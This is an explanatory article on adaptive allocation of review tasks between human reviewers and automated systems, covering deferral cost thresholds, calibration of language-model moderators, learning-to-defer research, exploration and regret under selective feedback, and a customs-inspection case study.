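# Adaptive allocation of review tasks between human reviewers and automated systems

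## What is being allocated, and which items should people review?

Adaptive allocation of review tasks divides a stream of items between human reviewers and automated systems, using a rule that changes as results come in. An item is one thing that needs a verdict, such as a social media post, a customs declaration, a language model's answer, or an action proposed by an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). An automated reviewer is a model or program that gives verdicts without a person. The routing policy is the rule that assigns each item to a person or an automated reviewer, and deferral means passing an item from the automated reviewer to a person.

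Organisations divide the work because they have far more items than reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, report that Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023. That is four million posts a month for each reviewer, so people can look at only a tiny share.

### The review loop

Most systems of this kind run through the same steps.

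1. An item arrives, along with whatever is on record about it, such as its category or sender.
2. The automated reviewer gives a verdict and a confidence signal. The signal may be the probability that a language model assigned to its chosen answer, a number that the model reports when asked how sure it is, or the output of a separate program trained to predict the model's mistakes.
3. The routing policy either lets the AI's verdict stand or defers the item to a person.
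4. People review the deferred items. They may also check some of the verdicts that the policy let stand. A random audit is a check of items drawn by chance, whatever the policy would have chosen.
5. The organisation compares the human verdicts with the AI's, revises its estimate of how accurate the AI is on each kind of item, and changes the routing policy to match.

In content moderation, Lykouris and Weng split the middle of this loop into three decisions: whether a post stays up for now (classification), whether it joins the queue for human review (admission), and which waiting post the next free reviewer sees (scheduling). The reviewer's verdict corrects the AI's decision if it was wrong and becomes a labelled example for training the AI, so each review also affects later items.

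A fixed policy leaves out step 5. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.8 for harmfulness, keeps those below 0.2 and sends the rest to reviewers. A new slang word for a drug spreads, and the AI gives posts with the word a score of 0.1. Under a fixed policy, those posts stay up until somebody rewrites the rule. With an adaptive policy, a random audit finds several violations among them, and the platform starts sending posts with the word to reviewers. It stops sending them once the AI has learned the word and agrees with the reviewers on several hundred such posts.

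The difference between fixed and adaptive policies also matters when checking AI outputs. A company might use one language model to check the answers that another gives to customers, and have people read every answer about refunds. Under a fixed policy, this division of work stays the same whatever the reviewers find. If they overturn the checker on 1% of refund answers but on 30% of a small sample of warranty answers, an adaptive policy would move most of the human reading to warranties.

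Fixed policies are common and can be elaborate. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes several ways to use a language model alongside human moderators. The model can remove harmless items from a queue before people see it, take over a queue completely if it matches or beats human raters, or rate items that a person also rates, so that a confident disagreement brings in another human rater. If the model takes over a queue, users' appeals should not go back to the same model.

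### The cost rule

Which items should people review? The answer is simplest when the organisation already knows how accurate everyone is. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right about an item and *h* the probability that a person is right. Let *E* be the cost of a wrong verdict and *R* the cost of a human review. If the AI decides alone, the expected cost is *E*(1 − *a*). If a person decides, it is *R* + *E*(1 − *h*), because the organisation pays for the review and still bears the cost of any human error. Deferral is the cheaper choice when

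*E*(1 − *a*) > *R* + *E*(1 − *h*), or equivalently *a* < *h* − *R*/*E*.

The quantity *h* − *R*/*E* is the deferral threshold, the AI accuracy below which an item goes to a person.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs 10, a human review costs 2, and people are always right. The AI should then decide items on which its accuracy is above a threshold of 1 − 2/10, or 80%. At 90% accuracy, the AI's verdict costs 1 on average, compared with 2 for a person's. At 70%, it costs 3, so a person should decide. If people err 5% of the time, a human verdict costs 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 on average, and the threshold falls to 75%. An item on which the AI is 78% accurate would then move from a person to the AI, because the AI's verdict costs 2.2, which is above 2 but below 2.5.

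Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a review cost 0.5 instead of 2, infallible people should review every item on which the AI is less than 95% accurate. If it cost 6, the threshold would drop to 40%.

The rule applies to each item, or to each group of similar items, and gives poor results if an organisation applies it to an overall average. Suppose the AI is 97% accurate on 700 easy items and 65% accurate on 300 hard ones. Its average accuracy is 87.4%, which is above the threshold and so seems to justify full automation, at an expected cost of 1,260. Sending all 1,000 items to infallible human reviewers would cost 2,000. Leaving the easy items to the AI and sending the hard ones to those reviewers would cost 210 + 600 = 810.

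This calculation relies on two assumptions that rarely hold in practice: that a reviewer is available whenever the policy assigns one, and that human errors are random rather than systematic.

### Two thresholds

Automated reviewers often score how likely an item is to be harmful or fraudulent, and an organisation can turn the cost rule into two cut-offs on that score. The system passes items below the lower cut-off, blocks items above the upper one, and sends the rest to people. If items scored *p* are harmful with probability *p*, the AI's best verdict is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. An 80% deferral threshold therefore means cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8, and a 75% threshold means 0.25 and 0.75.

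The two cut-offs need not be symmetrical. If letting a harmful post through costs 20, removing a harmless one costs 10, and infallible review still costs 2, the lower cut-off is 0.1, because keeping a post without review is worthwhile only if 20*p* is less than 2. The upper cut-off is 0.8, because removing a post without review is worthwhile if 10(1 − *p*) is less than 2.

Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, propose a similar band for deciding which machine-learning conference papers get one additional human reviewer. A language model compares submissions in pairs before anyone reads them, and the papers nearest the acceptance line get the extra review. In a sample of 1,000 submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference, 41% of the papers in the model's band also fell in the band later produced by human scores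 and decisions, compared with 30% expected from a random choice. For a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, the estimated gain over random placement is 24 better decisions. This gain is small and uncertain, since the confidence interval for the value of an extra review near the line is consistent with a gain of anywhere from about 3 to 45.

An item far from the cut-off can need human review more than a borderline one. Lykouris and Weng point out that moderation systems often base their cut-offs on the expected harm of a type of post, which hides how much posts of that type differ. Suppose harmless posts score below zero and harmful posts score above it. One type of post always scores 0.1. Another scores −1 nine times in ten and 5 the tenth time, for an average of −0.4. The first type is closer to zero, but reviewing it reveals nothing new, since every such post is slightly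 harmful. Reviewing the second type would catch the one post in ten that is harmful.

### Calibration

A cut-off at 80% confidence is useful only if about 80% of the verdicts the AI gives with that confidence are right. A confidence signal is calibrated when the stated confidence approximately matches the share of correct verdicts at every level.

Language models often fall short of this. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public safety benchmarks into one test of about 1,400 items, half harmful and half benign. Some items pair a user's prompt with a model's response, so the test covers AI outputs as well as human posts. All six general-purpose models tested, which were open-weight and had 7 to 32 billion parameters, were overconfident. Their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from roughly 0.13 to 0.37.

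Temperature scaling, a simple correction, removes much of the gap. It divides the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of one answer over that of the other) by a single number, the temperature, which is fitted on items with known answers. Hu found that it cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With a temperature of 3, for example, a stated confidence of 95% becomes about 73%. In the running example, that item would move from the AI to a person.

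However, temperature scaling never changes how items rank by confidence. An organisation that has people review the least confident half of its items will pick the same ones before and after scaling. How well this works depends on whether the AI's mistakes are concentrated in that half. When Hu set aside the least confident half for human review, the error rate on the remaining half was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, down from 17.3% on all items. For OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7%, down from about 32%, although that model had one of the lowest calibration errors in the group. An organisation choosing an automated reviewer therefore needs to measure calibration and ranking separately.

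### Comparing the AI with the person

Even if an AI is perfectly calibrated, the cost rule also requires knowing how well a person would do on the same item. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is often wrong about a type without pigment. If a doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain verdict, although its low confidence suggests passing the case to the doctor.

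The running example shows how the comparison works with three items.

| Item | AI accuracy | Human accuracy | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if a person decides | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 3.0 | 6.0 | AI |
| B | 75% | 99% | 2.5 | 2.1 | Person |
| C | 85% | 99% | 1.5 | 2.1 | AI |

A policy based only on AI confidence would defer item A first, doubling its expected cost. The policy should instead rank items by the human error rate minus the AI error rate. Items where this difference is largest should stay with the AI, and human review is worth the fee only where the AI's error rate exceeds the human one by more than *R*/*E*, here 20 percentage points.

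Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tested this ranking on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They trained one network to predict where the diagnostic algorithm would err and another to predict where doctors would. They treated the grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion as the right answer. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. The best division of the images between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%, even though doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images.

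Part of that gain came from reassigning the doctors' time saved on images the algorithm handled alone to the remaining images, some of which then got more than one opinion. Raghu and colleagues also tried routing by the algorithm's uncertainty alone. This beat both doctors alone and the algorithm alone, but by less than routing by the predicted difference did. Using uncertainty, they could set aside a group of images on which the algorithm made no errors that made up 35% of the total, compared with 44% using the predicted difference. AI confidence is thus a usable first approximation when nothing is known about the reviewers, but it works less well the more their accuracy varies from item to item.

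### Learning to defer

The formal study of this problem grew out of work on classifiers that may decline to answer. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1957 and 1970. In this older setting, called rejection learning, each refusal has a constant cost *c*, measured relative to the cost of an error, and the best rule is to answer only when confidence is at least 1 − *c*. In the running example, a review costs 0.2 times as much as an error, so the threshold is again 80%.

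Madras and colleagues replaced the constant with the performance of the decision-maker who takes over, and called this learning to defer. Training minimises the loss of the whole system, which is the model's loss on the items it keeps plus the decision-maker's loss on the items it passes on. Rejection learning is the special case in which the decision-maker does equally well on every item. Later work often writes the cost of deferral in the same form as the cost rule above. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines it as α times the expert's error plus β. In the running example, α = 10 and β = 2.

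*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed that when reviews are free, the optimal policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. It also gave a training method whose ideal solution is that policy. The method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, because a limited classifier trained separately may use its capacity on items that the expert would have handled anyway. If the classifier is good enough everywhere, it also works to train it alone, separately estimate how often the expert is right, and compare that with the classifier's chance of being right.

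Joint training helps more when the classifier is more limited. On an image-recognition task with only 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who was perfect on half of the categories, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training 62.3%. The gap was much smaller on a set of 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, with a simulated expert who did worse on tweets in African-American English. Joint training scored 92.9% and separate training 92.4%, while a rule that used the expert's true error rates scored 93.2%.

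In the tweet experiment, the classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-positive rates. The gap for one of the simulated experts was only 0.03. But when Mozannar and Sontag combined the classifier with this expert by comparing their confidence, the gap rose to 0.449. A routing policy can treat groups more unequally than either reviewer would alone, so an organisation has to measure fairness on the combined system.

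Most of this work assumes a complete data set with the right answer and the expert's verdict for every item, which is expensive to collect. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, note that standard training with several experts requires every expert's output on every example. Their method chooses which expert to ask, and it matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries. However, it still needs the right answers in advance, which an organisation reviewing items as they arrive does not have.

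### A 2026 study of language-model moderators

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied when a language-model moderator should defer, which they call escalating. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, several Gemini models and open-weight Qwen and Llama models. One data set had 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other had 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, labelled for categories such as drugs and military conflict.

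Each model answered with one of four codes: no, yes, not enough evidence, or unclear definition. An item that lacks evidence can go to a senior reviewer, while an unclear definition is a reason to revise the moderation guidelines. A small statistical model then used these codes, the probabilities behind the answer, and the answering model's self-reported confidence to estimate the chance that the verdict was correct. If that chance was below a cut-off, the verdict went to a person. Each comparison policy used a single signal, such as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers.

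Combining the signals mostly reduced deferrals on the text data. Deferrals fell from 331 to 148 out of roughly 900 test verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, and from 315 to 227 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The results on video were mixed. GPT-4o's deferrals fell from 73 to 38 out of about 300 verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 90 to 20, but the combined score was worse than the single signals at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so the lower count does not prove that routing improved. Two of the open-weight models showed no cost advantage on video.

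The study's headline savings are too large. For GPT-4o-mini on text, Bachar and colleagues report that expected cost falls from $132 under the best single signal to $38. Their formula adds the cost of every error that slips through and subtracts the cost of every error a person catches, so it counts the saving from each caught error twice. The published totals imply that about 100 of the 148 deferred verdicts were wrong and about 50 wrong verdicts went through. Without the double counting, errors and reviews together cost about $123, compared with about $219 for the single signal and $127 for accepting every model verdict.

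So the combined score was much better than the simple one, but barely better than no human review. This is because the study set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error. Under the cost rule, review is then worthwhile only where the AI is right less than 36% of the time, and few items meet that condition. At the running example's ratio of 20%, the same deferrals would have saved far more.

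### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Bachar and colleagues trained their router once, on items whose right answers they already had, and then kept it fixed. An adaptive policy has to estimate the AI's accuracy while it routes live items, so two uses of human effort compete.

Exploitation means allocating review according to what looks best on current data. If the AI's estimated accuracy in a category is 85%, exploitation means leaving that category to the AI. Exploration means reviewing items partly to learn how reliable a reviewer is. If the 85% estimate is based on 20 items, the true figure could easily be below 80%, and a few more reviews may be worth doing even though each one looks like a waste at the time.

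Regret is the extra cost that a learning policy incurs compared with a policy given the true accuracies from the start. Suppose the AI is 90% accurate on some category. A policy with that information would use the AI, at an average cost of 1 per item, so a learning policy that sends the first 100 items to infallible people, at 2 each, has a regret of 100. If the AI is only 70% accurate and the learning policy relies on it, each item costs an average of 3 where a review would have cost 2, and regret grows by 1 per item for as long as the mistake lasts. Under a good learning policy, regret grows more and more slowly, so the average regret per item shrinks towards zero.

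How fast a policy can learn depends on the feedback it gets. With full feedback, the organisation learns the right answer to every item, as when people have labelled an entire test set. With selective feedback, it learns the right answer only for items that a person reviewed, so if the policy wrongly relies on the AI, the organisation may never see the evidence of the mistake. Delayed feedback arrives after the policy has routed many later items. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the policy affects the delay, because each post it sends to human reviewers lengthens the queue for the next one.

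## How can a policy learn when only reviewed items reveal the right answer?

Under selective feedback, a policy that stops reviewing a category gets no more evidence about it. A policy that always acts on its best current estimate may therefore never correct a mistaken decision to stop reviewing.

### The greedy trap

A greedy policy always acts on its current estimates. In the running example, it lets the AI decide wherever the AI's observed accuracy is at least 80%. Suppose people review the first three items in a new category and the AI is right on all three. Its observed accuracy is 100%, so review stops. If the AI's true accuracy is 70%, this happens with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Without further review, no new evidence can correct the estimate, so the policy keeps losing 1 per item compared with human review, or about 10,000 over the next 10,000 items.

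The real risk is higher, because a policy that keeps reviewing after an early error gets more chances to stop by mistake. If the AI makes one error in the first three items and then gets two right, its accuracy is 80%, so review stops. For an AI with 70% accuracy, the chance that review has stopped by the fifth item is 56%. A longer trial lowers the risk. If people always review 20 items before the policy decides, the same AI still reaches 80% on those items about 24% of the time.

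An estimate of an AI's accuracy that is too low corrects itself. If an AI with 90% accuracy happens to make an error early on, people keep reviewing its verdicts and the estimate recovers. So the mistaken estimates that last are the ones that lead to too little review.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, measured the harm from greedy learning in simulations built on real language-model answers. The model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The policy had to learn how accurate the model was at each score. An error counted as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.25, so the policy should defer when the model's accuracy is below 75%. On medical exam questions, with experts who answered immediately, the greedy policy's regret over 50,000 questions averaged 2,584. This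 was no better than the regret of 2,511 for a policy that treated the confidence score as the model's accuracy and never learned. Their algorithm, KL-PBD, which relies on the lower confidence bound explained below, had a regret of 113.

The greedy policy's results also depended heavily on luck. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, this time with limited expert capacity, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. The runs with the fewest reviews generally had the highest regret.

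### Random exploration and Thompson sampling

Every remedy for the greedy trap involves reviewing some items even when the current estimate of the benefit is below the review fee. The remedies differ in how they choose those items.

Random exploration is the simplest approach. An epsilon-greedy policy follows the greedy rule most of the time but sends a random share ε of items to people. With ε at 5%, a category stuck in the greedy trap still gets a review about once every 20 items. If the AI was right on the category's first three reviewed items and the next review finds an error, its observed accuracy drops to 75% and regular review resumes.

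However, random reviews never stop, even in categories where the AI has long since proved reliable. At 90% accuracy, each unnecessary review costs 1 more than the AI's verdict would. A 5% review rate adds an average of 0.05 per item, or 500 over 10,000 items and 50,000 over a million. To avoid this steady loss, the organisation has to lower ε as evidence builds up.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores more when the AI's accuracy is less certain. The policy keeps a probability distribution over that accuracy, draws one value from it at random for each new item, and acts as if that value were true. If all accuracies from 0 to 100% were equally likely at the start, then after three correct verdicts there is still a 41% chance that the AI's accuracy is below 80%, so the next item has a 41% chance of going to a person. After 18 correct verdicts out of 20, the figure is 18%. The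 policy can't get stuck as it did under the greedy rule, because some chance of review always remains. However, that chance depends on the starting distribution, so an organisation that starts very confident in the AI will be slow to find the AI's mistakes.

All of this assumes that people review whatever the policy sends them. In *SEL-BALD*, Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky studied cases where people may refuse, such as a fraud investigator who turns down a remote case or a doctor who won't approve a biopsy. A refusal uses the expert's time without revealing the right answer. In their experiments, having a person consider a case cost 1 and obtaining the answer cost another 5. Their method therefore also learns how likely people are to accept each request. One version draws that likelihood at random, as in Thompson sampling, and another uses a high estimate.

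### Optimism about review and pessimism about the AI

A policy can use a fixed rule based on confidence bounds instead of a random draw. An upper confidence bound is the highest value of an unknown quantity consistent with the data, and a lower confidence bound is the lowest. The policy can use the upper bound on the value of a review or the lower bound on the AI's accuracy.

In the running example, a review prevents an expected error cost of 10(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy, and costs 2, so its net value is 10(1 − *a*) − 2. Because this value rises as *a* falls, being optimistic about review is equivalent to being pessimistic about the AI, and leads to more checking when data are scarce. Suppose the AI has been right on 90% of a small sample, but an accuracy as low as 39% is still consistent with the data. The best estimate of a review's net value is 10 × 0.1 − 2 = −1, but the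 optimistic estimate is 10 × 0.61 − 2 = 4.1, so a person reviews the item.

If the optimism is wrong, the policy requests an unnecessary review, but that review also narrows the bound. Under selective feedback, the policy can't correct excessive optimism about the AI this way, because it gets no new data when it lets the AI decide.

### A worked lower bound

Saketos and colleagues calculate the lower bound with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability explains data generated by another. Let *N* be the number of reviewed items in a category, *â* the AI's observed accuracy on them, and *T* the horizon, meaning the total number of items the policy will handle. The lower bound is the smallest accuracy *q* for which

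*N* · kl(*â*, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*,

where kl(*â*, *q*) = *â* log(*â*/*q*) + (1 − *â*) log((1 − *â*)/(1 − *q*)) and the logarithms are natural.

The bound is the lowest accuracy that could have produced such good results without extraordinary luck. If the true accuracy were *q*, the chance of observing *â* or better in *N* reviews would be at most *e* to the power −*N* · kl(*â*, *q*). The formula rules out *q* once this figure falls below 1/(*T* log *T*), which is about 1 in 92,000 for a horizon of 10,000 items.

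For that horizon, the right-hand side is 9.21 + 2.22 = 11.43. After 20 reviews, kl can be at most 11.43/20 = 0.57. With an observed accuracy of 90%, the smallest *q* that meets this condition is about 0.39.

| AI verdicts right | Observed accuracy | Lower bound on accuracy | Decision under the lower bound | Chance of review under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.02 | Person | 41% |
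| 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.39 | Person | 18% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 0.77 | Person | About 0.01% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 0.81 | AI alone | Below 0.001% |

The three correct verdicts that misled the greedy policy raise the lower bound only to 2%. The AI decides alone only once the bound passes 80%, which takes about 312 reviews at 90% observed accuracy. Thompson sampling reduces reviews much sooner because it responds to ordinary uncertainty about the AI's accuracy, whereas the bound guards against a very rare run of luck. An organisation may not need this much caution. In the medical test, a variant of KL-PBD with a less strict bound lowered regret from 113 to 42.

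The bound applies to each category separately, so using narrower categories increases the total number of reviews needed. If an organisation splits 10,000 items into 50 categories of 200, a category with 90% observed accuracy cannot reach the 312 reviews it needs, so people review every item in it. Broader categories supply enough data but may combine items on which the AI performs very differently.

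### Logarithmic and square-root regret

Researchers compare learning policies by how fast their total regret grows with the number of items. With linear regret, the average loss per item never shrinks. The greedy policy and random exploration at a constant rate both have this problem. With logarithmic regret, each tenfold increase in the number of items adds roughly the same amount to the total. With square-root regret, a hundredfold increase in items multiplies the total by ten, so the average loss per item falls to a tenth.

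Both slower rates can describe the same policy. The table applies the lower bound to one category in the running example, assuming the AI's observed accuracy stays equal to its true accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Reviews needed, 10,000 items | Regret, 10,000 items | Reviews needed, 1 million items | Regret, 1 million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 122 | 183 | 175 | 263 |
| 90% | 312 | 312 | 448 | 448 |
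| 85% | 1,364 | 682 | 1,962 | 981 |
| 82% | 8,900 | 1,780 | 12,800 | 2,560 |
| 81% | All 10,000 | 1,000 | 51,900 | 5,190 |

For any fixed accuracy well above the threshold, regret grows logarithmically with the number of items, *T*. At 90% accuracy, a stream 100 times as long needs only 44% more reviews. Saketos and colleagues also proved that no policy that performs well at every accuracy can do much better in the long run. In this example, their minimum is about 27 log *T*, or 251 for 10,000 items, compared with 312 for the rule above.

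The square-root rate describes the worst case. An accuracy just above 80% is hard to tell apart from one just below it, but confusing the two adds little loss per item. The total loss is greatest when the accuracy is far enough from 80% for each mistake to matter but close enough to be hard to distinguish. The greatest loss is about 1,900 for 10,000 items, at an accuracy just under 82%, and about 23,000 for a million items, at an accuracy of about 80.2%. The square root accounts for a factor of ten in this twelvefold increase, and the logarithm accounts for the rest.

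An organisation whose AI is clearly good or clearly bad in each category can expect to need extra reviews for learning only near the start. If many categories lie close to the threshold, the extra reviews continue for much longer, although each one wastes little.

In harder versions of the problem, regret can grow faster than the square root of the horizon *T*. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues allow the pool of experts to change over time. They prove regret proportional to *T* to the power 2/3 in general, and to the square root of *T* under a low-noise condition, which roughly means that few items are close calls. For a horizon of 10,000, ignoring constants, these rates give about 464 and 100.

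### What becomes known after each decision

A regret guarantee holds only for the kind of feedback it assumes. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr et al., 2024) studies deferral with a limited budget for consulting people. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag et al., 2021) and *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) study systems that either answer or spend resources to learn the right answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) studies forecasts, where the outcome becomes known regardless of who made the prediction.

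| Setting | Known after the AI decides | Known after a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues, bandit feedback | How well the AI did | How well the person did |
| Reid and colleagues, full information | How well the AI did | How well the person did and how well the AI would have done |
| Gangrade and colleagues; Baharav and colleagues | Nothing | The right answer |
| Montreuil and colleagues | The right answer, but no expert's answer | The right answer and the chosen expert's answer |

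Content moderation usually resembles the third row. If the AI wrongly leaves a post up, the platform may never find out. A company that approves card payments is closer to the first row, because customers later dispute many fraudulent charges. The company learns much less about the payments it blocks.

In work published in 2018, Corinna Cortes and colleagues analyzed the reverse of selective feedback, where the system learns the right answer only when it answers. For example, if the system sends a user elsewhere, it may get no report of the outcome. Gangrade and colleagues consider both versions reasonable but say it is unclear what results for one imply for the other.

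### Deferral under a consultation budget

Reid and colleagues treat the problem as a contextual bandit, a series of choices in which the policy sees a description of each item before choosing and then learns only the payoff of the option it chose. The two options are the AI, which is free, and a person, whose fee may vary from item to item and comes out of a fixed total budget.

A review whose benefit exceeds its fee may still be a poor use of a limited budget, because the same money might do more good on a later item. The policy therefore puts a price on budget use, which it raises when spending runs ahead of an even pace and lowers when spending falls behind. For each item, it multiplies this price by a low estimate of the fee, subtracts the result from a high estimate of the person's performance, and compares that with a high estimate of the AI's performance.

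Regret grows roughly as the square root of *T*, the number of items, provided the budget exceeds the order of √*d* · *T*^(3/4), where *d* is the number of features describing an item. In one simulation with 20 features, 50,000 items and a budget of 8,000, regret grew more slowly than the number of items. The formula gives a threshold of about 15,000 for this case, but it leaves out constants, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

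The result also assumes that performance follows a generalised linear model, in which a weighted sum of the features determines expected performance. DeSalvo and colleagues say this assumption is often too restrictive. Reid and colleagues offer a neural-network version for data that don't fit the model. Their main experiments all use full information, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform with less feedback.

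Using this method with selective feedback would bring back the greedy trap. Suppose the AI has been right on 14 of 20 reviewed items, and its true accuracy is 70%. The same formula as before gives an upper bound of about 98% on its accuracy, so an optimistic policy would let the AI decide. Under Reid and colleagues' feedback, the AI's failures would then become visible and the bound would fall. Under selective feedback, the policy never learns whether those decisions were right, so the bound stays where it is and the policy loses 1 per item indefinitely.

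The problem is reversed in Montreuil and colleagues' setting, where the AI's errors are always visible but the policy sees an expert's answer only if it consults that expert. The policy also has to learn how to correct each expert, such as a weather model that always forecasts too high. It may stop consulting an expert whose early answers look poor, even though that expert's answers would be valuable once corrected. To prevent this, the method adds a bonus for consulting experts when its estimates for them are still uncertain. This keeps regret to about √*T* · log *T*, but the proof assumes that the policy sees the outcome every time.

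### Selective classification

Gangrade and colleagues' method works with the same feedback that causes the greedy trap. One of their examples is a smart speaker that either classifies a request itself or sends it to a larger model in the cloud. The method starts with a list of *N* candidate rules, each of which determines whether to answer an item or abstain, and what answer to give.

1. If all the remaining rules agree on an item, the system does what they say.
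2. If they disagree, the system abstains with probability *p* and learns the right answer. Otherwise it gives one of the answers that the remaining rules suggest.
3. When an abstention shows that a rule would have answered wrongly, the system discards that rule.

A bad rule can make roughly 1/*p* mistakes before a random check catches it. With *N* rules and *T* items, the system makes at most *N*/*p* mistakes and abstains at most *pT* times more than the best rule, ignoring constants and logarithms. For four rules and 10,000 items, both limits are 200 when *p* = 2%. Halving *p* would halve the limit on extra abstentions and double the limit on mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this trade-off as *T* grows.

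Their benchmark is a rule that never makes a mistake. If the AI is 90% accurate in a category and no rule can predict its errors, every rule that answers will eventually fail a check, and the system will abstain from then on. The running example's cost rule would instead leave that category to the AI. The guarantee is therefore better suited to organisations that can't tolerate errors than to those weighing errors against review fees.

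Baharav and colleagues allow the policy some errors but limit the error rate. Their motivating example is a hospital that either tests a patient for a disease or predicts the result from symptoms, and learns the truth only from tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong results among all patients so far must stay below a limit α at every point in time. The method tests patients whose predicted risk is within a band around 50%, and widens the band to allow for uncertainty in its risk estimates. It runs more tests than a policy that knew the true risks from the start, and the difference grows roughly as the square root of the number of patients, *T*.

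Keeping the error rate within the limit at every moment requires great caution early on. With a limit of 5%, a single error among the first 19 patients would break it. If δ is also 5%, one of the method's safety margins alone is enough to have every patient tested until about the 4,500th. In simulations with a somewhat simplified version, the error rate started far below the limit and approached it without crossing. A policy given the true risks but designed to meet the limit only on average often exceeded it.

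The guarantee depends on a logistic model, which converts a weighted sum of symptoms into a probability of disease. Each test can improve the model's predictions for all patients, so the method avoids the problem of small categories. The guarantee also assumes that even the ideal policy keeps testing some patients, which ensures a steady supply of answers. But these answers come mostly from borderline patients. If the model is wrong about patients it rates as clearly healthy or clearly sick, the tests may not reveal the error.

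In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025) describe a system that avoids errors by answering only when the answer follows from earlier reviews. Each item is a point in space and each label covers a convex region, so an item that lies between points people have given the same label must have that label too. A person decides all other items. For *T* items in *d* dimensions, regret is of the order of (log *T*)^*d*. Ignoring constants, regret for 10,000 items is about 9 in one dimension and 780 in three, but in five dimensions it exceeds the number of items. Language models represent texts in far more dimensions than that, so Réveillard and colleagues also propose a looser version that answers more often but is sometimes wrong.

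They also show that their result requires items to arrive at random. An opponent who chooses the items can keep placing the next one where the boundary between two labels is still uncertain, so the system either sends almost every item to a person or keeps making errors. Gangrade and colleagues' guarantee holds against such an opponent because their method has a finite list of rules to eliminate, whereas a boundary can lie in infinitely many places.

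## How much review should go to exploration, and how does change affect the answer?

Most of the policies described so far assume that the AI's accuracy in a category stays the same, so they explore heavily at first and then almost stop. Drift is change over time in the items, the AI or the people that makes old performance data misleading. Suppose the AI in the running example is 90% accurate for 5,000 items and then drops to 70%. The lower-bound policy stops reviewing after about 312 items, so it doesn't detect the drop and loses 1 per item on the remaining 5,000. Under drift, some exploration has to continue for as long as the system runs.

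### Customs inspection in three countries

Some of the best evidence on how much to explore comes from customs. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2023) replayed several years of import declarations from three African countries, labelled M, N and T. Officers there had inspected nearly everything, so the records include inspection results even for items that a policy would have skipped. Most customs offices inspect only a small share of imports, perhaps 1–5%.

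The replay started with one month of inspection results. The inspection rate then fell by ten percentage points a week from 100% until it reached 10%, where it stayed. Each week a policy chose which declarations to inspect, received results only for those, and retrained its model on them. Under pure exploitation, a fraud-detection model called DATE chose every inspection. Under the mixed policy, DATE chose 90% of the inspections and an exploration method chose the other 10%, which was 1% of all declarations once the inspection rate reached 10%.

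Kim and colleagues divided the extra tax each policy collected by the maximum that the same number of inspections could have raised. The table gives 13-week averages.

| Country | Exploitation only | 90% exploitation, 10% random | 90% exploitation, 10% best elaborate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% | 61.8% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% | 57.7% |

In country T, pure exploitation collapsed repeatedly, although its training data kept growing. Trade there had changed. For one group of goods, two countries had been the main suppliers until a third took over from 2017. DATE kept sending officers to importers it already rated as suspicious, so it learned little about others. Its 410,949 inspections covered only 1,392 importers and reached just 74 of the 1,652 importers with a pattern of sporadic fraud.

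The mixed policy made the same number of inspections but used 41,100 of them for exploration, which covered 8,744 importers. The results also changed the exploitation inspections, which now covered 7,944 importers. Most of the gain must have come from this better targeting, because a random 1% of declarations holds only about 1% of the revenue. Exploration also displaced little of value, because the inspections it replaced were the least promising on DATE's list.

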